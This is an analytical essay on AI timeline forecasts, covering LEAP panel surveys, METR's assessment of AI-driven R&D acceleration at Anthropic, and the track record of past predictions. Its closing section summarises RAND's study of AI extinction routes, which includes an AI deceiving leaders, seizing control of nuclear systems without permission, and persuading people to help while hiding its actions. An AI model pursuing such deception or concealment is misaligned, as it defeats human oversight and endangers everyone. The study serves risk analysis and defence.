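In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that repeatedly surveys the same group of experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

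Some of those forecasts already look slow. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had also underestimated AI's progress on three earlier benchmarks.

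LEAP's most widely quoted result concerns three scenarios for the end of 2030. They describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Does about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Load dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than people |
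| Moderate | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Wash dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere a person can |
| Rapid | Cuts years of research to months or days | Outperforms every freelance software engineer | Can help in any home or factory |

The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. It later corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). That leaves about half for the moderate scenario.

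*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), used the same scenarios but asked for probabilities. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and these are the averages for three of its groups:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters (38) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public (401) | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

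Superintelligence by 2030 would go beyond the rapid scenario in mental work, so most people would presumably count it as rapid. If so, the last column is an upper limit on the chance these groups gave it. The limit is rough because the rapid scenario also requires very good robots, and a panel might be unsure whether a world with superintelligent software but clumsy robots qualifies.

The economists may not have been picturing superintelligence. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that the US economy would grow about 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s, compared with a recent average of 2.4%. Some of them expected slow adoption to hold growth down. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they expected such AI at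 different times.

### The dispute over the scenario question

Yarrow Bouchard, who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the near future, criticized the LEAP question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Panelists had to choose the "best matching" of the three scenarios, with no option slower than "slow". Bouchard considers the slow scenario close to AGI already, and argues that presenting it as the minimum could lead panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would. For comparison, forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

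Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that a panelist who expected stagnation could still choose "slow" as the closest match. He said that the question was never meant to cover extreme outcomes, that other LEAP questions covered them, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. He agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching". Bouchard answered that anchoring was still a concern, and that the institute could measure it only by testing another version of the question.

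Bouchard is right that asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters, and the 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey shows that the effect can be huge. Bouchard's claim that the slow scenario assumes too much now looks weaker. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching all of the scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. AI's time horizon at 50% success has since passed eight hours, so AI seems to have reached at least the software part, though this doesn't show that it can do what the scenario expects of household robots.

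A different problem led to the institute's correction. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that panelists had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%, or 27%, nearly three times her 10% probability.

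It is also unclear which question people answered. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it, and titotal thinks many others probably did the same, because the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages. The institute defended its approach by saying that it can score a prediction about a future vote, while people may never agree on which scenario came about. It also said the report's main findings rested on several other questions. That is fair, but the 23% figure still isn't the experts' probability of rapid progress. The later survey by Karger and colleagues is better evidence on that point, though it uses the same three scenarios and so may anchor respondents in the same way.

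### The June 2026 update

LEAP asked its panel a more direct question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost at most five times as much as the human labor. This definition leaves out manual work, so it is much closer to the 2030 forecasts than HLMI is. It is still a lower bar than superintelligence, and somewhat lower than Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

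The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2047.

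These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they make it look closer than the panel thought it was. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an overall median in the late 2050s. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a similar but more demanding milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The panel's answers about coding help explain the difference. METR's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but 8 hours only in 2030. Each increase is a little more than one doubling, but the first takes eight months and the second at least three years. Experts therefore seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply after 2026, while Kokotajlo expected the time horizon to keep doubling about every four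 months. Some experts may have answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

Superforecasters expected the 8-hour horizon in 2028, and the experts expected it in 2030. By May 8, before the survey closed, METR had measured a horizon of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel had also raised its estimate of AI's effect on society since the previous summer. Panelists rated the likely effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts gave Levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of 35%.

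Superintelligence in 2030 would surely put AI at one of those levels by 2040, unless governments prevented its use. The 35% also includes scenarios where superintelligence arrives later in the 2030s, or where weaker AI changes society that much. So the panel took the possibility of enormous change seriously but gave superintelligence by 2030 a much smaller chance than the forecasters in the previous section do. The panel answered several months before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic.

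### Anthropic's staff and the US public

In a newer survey, staff at an AI company had much earlier expectations. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff similar questions. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In a second public poll in September, 44% expected this. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers said 28% of theirs.

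The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought current AI could plan, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do research on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

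TecnoAndroid infers that privileged access to Anthropic's models can't explain the gap, because the groups would then disagree about the present too. That doesn't quite follow, since staff who try one unreleased model after another also see how quickly the models improve, and the groups differ over that speed. But the staff, like the company's leaders, have a financial interest in AI's success, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company.

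Even Anthropic's staff were more cautious than the AI Futures Project about how soon AI could take over AI research. The median employee expected that by the end of 2030 AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Under the simple formula in Thomas Kwa's METR model, that would multiply research labor by 20, enough for a very large speedup if computing power kept up. But people would still do the other 5%, three years after the date by which the AI Futures Project now expects an AI that could replace all human researchers. As with LEAP, these answers came before the autumn.

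### Why sceptics expect later dates

Sceptics often accept the measured progress but doubt that it will lead to AGI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. One crucial difference is how much they think benchmark scores indicate about progress toward high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Two people could therefore predict the same scores for 2030 but give dates for AGI that are twenty years apart.

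One LEAP panelist similarly wrote that if METR's time-horizon trend held, AI in 2030 would be able to do software tasks that take people weeks or months, and that this mostly sounded like the moderate scenario. Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder may need a horizon of only about a year, so on his view AI with a horizon of several months would be close to setting off much faster progress. Both were extending the same trend, but they disagreed about whether AI that is very good at coding will go on to speed up everything else.

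Others think current methods lack something essential. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question gave no date and did not define AGI. Respondents could also have expected researchers to find the missing methods soon, so the result is only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive.

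Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can't reach AGI however large they become. He argues that text carries too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of that world to predict the results of its actions and plan. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that follows this approach, so he too has a commercial interest in the answer.

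Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, has called language models a dead end. He thinks they mainly learn to imitate what people have written, while animals and people learn throughout their lives from the results of their actions. Dwarkesh Patel made a milder version of this argument in 2025. He argued that a new employee is useful after six months because she has learned from her mistakes and picked up how the company works. A language model may start out more capable, but it doesn't build up that kind of skill from one session to the next. Patel expected this problem to delay progress, but he thought researchers would eventually solve it.

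People who expect superintelligence by 2030 can reply that automated AI researchers would help find the missing method. That reply works only if AI can take over research without the method. Choosing experiments well over several years may depend on the sort of learning that Sutton and Patel describe, in which case research taste would improve more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects. Companies might also work around the lack of such learning by retraining their models often and letting them keep detailed notes.

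AI's uneven abilities also make forecasts hard to compare. Superintelligence has to excel at virtually all cognitive tasks, so its arrival date depends on the important abilities that AI is slowest to develop. Suppose AI far surpasses people in mathematics, programming and most sciences in 2028, but doesn't surpass the best managers and negotiators until 2040. By the strict definition, superintelligence arrives in 2040, although much of what people hope for or fear from it could happen a decade earlier. Two forecasters might therefore agree about everything AI will be able to do each year, yet give different dates because they define superintelligence differently.

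Some critics conclude that "superintelligence" does not usefully describe a single thing. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is not a single scale on which AI climbs past humans, and that an AI system's power to change its surroundings matters more. They also pointed out that people already work with powerful tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. The AI Futures Project's scale of standard deviations is open to the criticism about a single scale because it uses one number to describe very different skills. The group's tests of whose work a system could replace avoid much of the problem.

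The mathematical results of autumn 2026 count against the stronger forms of scepticism. In LEAP's slow scenario for 2030, AI rarely produces new and workable solutions to hard problems, and in mathematics AI passed that point four years early. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check each step of a proof, which gives the system reliable feedback on thousands of attempts. A manager or a medical researcher may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. The autumn's proofs are therefore weaker evidence about the kind of learning that Sutton and Patel think is missing. A better test would be to put an AI in an unfamiliar job for several months and see whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

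## Evidence on the date: AI speeding up AI research, and how past forecasts have done

The forecasts for 2030 depend on AI speeding up its own development. Until November 2026, outsiders could judge whether this was happening only from public models and what AI companies chose to disclose. METR then published a study of Anthropic's internal records and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI caused most of that speedup, it is already accelerating its own development, though the effect may still be too weak to produce superintelligence within four years.

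### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, staff numbers, figures on the efficiency of its algorithms and about 15 interviews with key employees. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

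The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated a 1.7-fold speedup. The estimate rose when newer results from unreleased models were included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Brinsa adds that including them made it seem more likely that the trend itself had sped up and that the earlier gains were not a single jump.

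After considering the rest of the evidence, most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff did not agree on AI's share. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit. The AI Futures Project used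 1.7 when it moved its dates earlier.

Doubling the pace of progress and holding it there would not by itself justify a 2030 date. It would produce a little over eight years of old-pace progress between November 2026 and the end of 2030. In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2050, 24 years later, if it came this century. If that expert had assumed the old pace, a doubling would bring the date forward only to about 2038. The early forecasts depend on the speedup continuing to grow. If progress ran at twice the old pace in the first year and the pace then rose by 50% each year, four years would produce about 16 years of old-pace progress.

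Anthropic had described the speedup more cautiously in its public August risk report, calling AI's effect on its research significant but less than twofold. A private version, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate only slightly under two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By late summer, the company and its reviewers were close on the size of the speedup and differed more over how to describe it.

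### How far to trust the figure

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate, but readers still have to take much of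 its judgment on trust.

The confidence interval also leaves out some uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

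The index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on these could be faster than progress on work with no clear right answer. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, automated tests decide whether AI has successfully repaired real software, but METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs by recent AI agents that passed. The bias could also run the other way, since METR saw evidence that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in AI's effects outside the laboratory.

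Anthropic may also have been unusually slow during the baseline period, which would make its later progress look faster. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023. The best explanation across the three was the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, after more than half of METR's baseline period had passed. Some of the apparent doubling may therefore reflect a new training method. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because METR's faster period starts eight months after that release.

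METR's estimate also covers only one company. Anthropic may have gained more from AI than its rivals have, or it may have been catching up with methods that others already used. A similar study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether the whole field has sped up.

### Why 12-fold productivity is not 12-fold progress

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal emoji polls on Slack, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff had reported half that for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

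People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR repeated in February 2026 that such estimates can be quite unreliable. People also tend to report how fast they work, which can rise much more than the value of what they produce. When METR surveyed AI users in spring 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in their work's value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

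Even if the 12-fold figure were correct, it could be consistent with a mere doubling of progress. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work, measured by the time that work used to take, by a factor *s*. If nothing else gets faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*]

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a whole project can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. A ten-week research project might consist of 5.5 weeks of programming and analysis and 4.5 weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming and analysis 12 times as fast, they take about three days, but the experiments still take 4.5 weeks. The whole project then takes about five weeks, half the original time.

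| Share of the work that AI makes 12 times as fast | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 55% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.8 |
| 95% | 7.7 |

Speeding up the same tasks further brings diminishing returns. In the ten-week project, raising the gain on those tasks from 6-fold to 12-fold increases the overall speedup from 1.8 to 2.0, and a 24-fold gain increases it only to 2.1. Extending AI's help to more of the work matters far more. If AI also designed experiments that needed less computing time, or predicted which ones would fail, the other 4.5 weeks would shrink too. The early forecasters expect AI to gain this kind of research taste soon, and their dates depend more on that than on faster coding.

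Doing twice as much research may also produce less than twice as much progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. But researchers were presumably already running their most promising experiments, so the extra ones are probably worth less on average.

Anthropic's code output suggests that AI has a larger effect on its researchers than the simplest version of the formula allows. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A commenter on Kwa's analysis pointed out that useful code could at most have doubled if other work had taken half of everyone's time and AI had not sped that work up. Either extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, or Anthropic's staff now write a lot of code that they wouldn't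 have bothered with before.

Kwa (2026) found that, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' output. One simple model multiplies the square root of the amount of code by the square root of the amount of other work, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. A researcher's output is also different from the company's rate of progress, which depends partly on computing power.

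### Mathematical proofs and ordinary research work

The strongest evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. These results show that language models can do more than rearrange what people already know.

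AI researchers, like mathematicians, can check their results, in their case by measuring whether a new training method improves a model's scores. But this takes far more computing power than checking a proof, because it may require training a model, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. AI researchers therefore need good judgment about which few ideas to try.

Epoch AI tested something closer to that judgment in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their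 first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These are weaknesses in research taste. The two leading models also scored about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, despite a 17-point gap on real tasks. METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of that index, so the index's growth rate could double without useful research ability growing twice as fast.

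Epoch AI's results are still compatible with a large speedup at Anthropic. Epoch AI tested whether a model's work was good enough to replace an employee's, whereas Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant and can correct its mistakes. Anthropic also has stronger models than those it has released. METR concluded that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has similarly called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, and an intern can save experienced researchers a lot of time without being able to lead the research.

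These findings make substantial AI assistance with research very likely, but they don't prove that research can be fully automated. The mathematical results are a reason to expect automation sooner than most experts did in 2025, though Epoch AI's study casts doubt on whether higher benchmark scores will automatically lead to it.

### Chips and power

Computing power could limit the feedback loop even if AI's research taste improves. The same chips have to train new models, run experiments, serve customers and run the AI agents that do research. Replacing a thousand human programmers with a million AI agents doesn't add any chips for experiments.

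METR saw no evidence that shortages of training compute, experiment compute or data, or limits on algorithmic improvement, would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the supporting analysis. The 12-month outlook ends in late 2027, so it supports very early dates more than it supports 2030.

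If overall AI progress became twice as fast without faster growth in computing power, software research would have to have sped up a lot. In an invented but realistic example, the computing power for training the leading model grows fourfold each year, software efficiency grows threefold, and ability rises by the same amount with every doubling of the two combined. That gives about 3.6 doublings a year, 2 from computing power and 1.6 from software. Twice that pace would be about 7.2 doublings a year, and software would have to supply about 5.2 of them, more than three times as many as before.

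If the growth in computing power later fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, it would supply only 0.6 doublings a year. Total progress would still be about 1.6 times the old pace if software research continued as before. But researchers need computing power for experiments, so software research would probably slow too. How much it slowed would depend on how well AI could find improvements from small experiments.

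The leading AI companies have had rapidly growing revenue to spend on chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold early in 2026. Most of the increase in growth came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Todd was unsure whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast as it became a larger part of the total.

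More money can't immediately produce more chips or electricity, because chip factories, power plants and large grid connections take years to build. Construction already under way therefore largely determines how much computing power companies will have in 2027 and 2028. If automated researchers arrive in 2027, they will mostly work with those chips, and companies will need better software to get much further. If they arrive in 2029 or 2030, there will be more chips, but computing power may be growing more slowly by then. The limited supply of chips and power is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that automated research will lead very quickly to superintelligence than to doubt that automated research will arrive.

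### How past forecasts have done

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggested that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

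| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (over 1,000, surveyed December 2024) | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI's time horizon at 80% success reaches 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
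| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematics problem by December 2027. Three of his five formal forecasts came within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He thinks he may have overestimated the leading companies' revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic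 growth by now. AI's abilities therefore improved faster than expected, but the wider economic effects did not come sooner.

Specialists also underestimated the recent speedup. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's model, a speedup as large as the one METR reported was very unlikely.

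This record is a good reason to move the panels' dates earlier, but it is weak evidence about how much earlier. The forecasts in the table are not independent, because if models improve faster than expected, their mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue will probably all beat expectations. One unusually fast period could therefore make a whole group of forecasters look biased, and 18 months is too short to tell whether the bias will last. In other periods, forecasters expected progress too soon, such as when Moravec predicted AGI by 2010.

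The questions also overrepresent the kinds of work that AI learns most easily. Most of the large forecasting errors were about mathematics and programming, so a forecaster who underestimated FrontierMath scores might still be right that AI will take decades to match good managers or experimental scientists.

Some of the errors had causes that forecasters can correct. Todd was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the older one. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed both mistakes in late 2025. The LEAP panel gave its later AGI dates in spring 2026, when many of its members had probably seen how far off their earlier answers were, so the new dates are not necessarily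 wrong by as much as the old benchmark forecasts.

### What 2027 could settle

A repeat of METR's assessment would do more to settle the dispute than AI proving more theorems or earning more money in 2027, which early and late forecasters can both expect. If AI is taking over more of the research process, the speedup at Anthropic should rise well above a factor of two, perhaps to three or four by the end of the year. If it stays near two while the models get much better at coding and mathematics, then experiments, computing power or human judgment are probably holding progress back, which would favor dates in the 2030s or later.

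Another sign would be how AI companies use their human researchers. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project also expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If these forecasts are right, people should soon stop choosing most of the experiments, and companies should have little reason to compete for human researchers. If companies are still paying very high salaries in December 2027 for people who decide what to try next, the forecasts were too early.

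Forecasts of the time horizon at 80% success can be compared more precisely. Todd thought in October that his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was on track. Since the horizon reached three hours in April, that would be one doubling in eight months, half as fast as the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo had estimated. From six hours, a doubling every four months would bring the horizon to 48 hours by the end of 2027, and a doubling every eight months would bring it to about 17. The median LEAP expert expected it to reach eight hours only in 2030. A horizon of 17 hours by the end of 2027 would show that this expert was much too cautious, but it would also be evidence against the fastest forecasts. METR would need enough very long tasks to measure horizons like these reliably.

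Tests on less well-defined work may matter most. Epoch AI could repeat its test with new tasks and see whether models come up with original ideas, throw away weak first attempts and recognize which findings matter. Forecasters who give late dates for superintelligence expect these abilities to improve slowly, because people learn them over years of feedback. If a model met the standard on most of Epoch AI's research tasks in 2027, that would be strong evidence against their view.

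The public may not see the most important results. McCandlish promised another report on how fast Anthropic is progressing, but the company can keep redacting evidence and delay releasing its best models. Governments or companies might also slow development on purpose, which the early forecasts assume will not happen. Outsiders could tell a deliberate delay from a technical one only if they knew how much computing power the companies had used and which research they had stopped.

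## The case that AI's lack of physical means delays serious harm

A superintelligence would begin as software in data centers that people own, power and repair. Several writers have given reasons to think that its worst effects would therefore come well after the capability itself. Most of them were answering somewhat different questions, but their reasons combine into one argument:

1. Harm on the largest scale requires changes in the material world.
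2. AI can make those changes only through physical means, which include people acting for it.
3. Those means are scarce, slow to build and mostly run by people.
4. So the worst harm will come later than the capability.

The strong form of the argument is that an AI with no body poses no serious danger, while the moderate form is that the lack of physical means only delays the danger and closes off some routes to it.

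The strong form of the argument, that an AI without a body poses no danger, is hard to defend. A body is only one kind of physical means, and presidents and generals do most of their work by telling other people what to do. The strong form holds only if no person, company or machine would carry out an AI's instructions. Almost all the serious support is for the moderate form.

### RAND's study of extinction

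The first premise is easiest to defend for the worst possible harm, human extinction. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on national security, studied how an AI could cause this. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove this. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

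Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025 and covers nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team considered a government giving AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI deceiving leaders with propaganda or false technical data, and an AI taking control without permission. But people would probably survive even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads went off. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

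Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought engineered pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would need human helpers or very versatile robots to reach them. Meanwhile, the people who keep power stations and data centers running would also be dying. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk.

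Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable for people. That is less than the world's yearly output of plastic, but it would still take a large chemical industry to make. Producing 300 megatons over ten years would mean making 30 million tons a year and hiding it from international monitors. RAND called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help to cause it.

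Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

They thought the attempt would fail without all four. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

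The study is good evidence that extinction would take an enormous amount of physical work, but much weaker evidence about serious harm in general, because RAND counted only the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, so it would not count. The team also analyzed the three routes mostly one at a time. They acknowledge that an attacker might combine them, and that a small group of survivors could die out in a later natural catastrophe.

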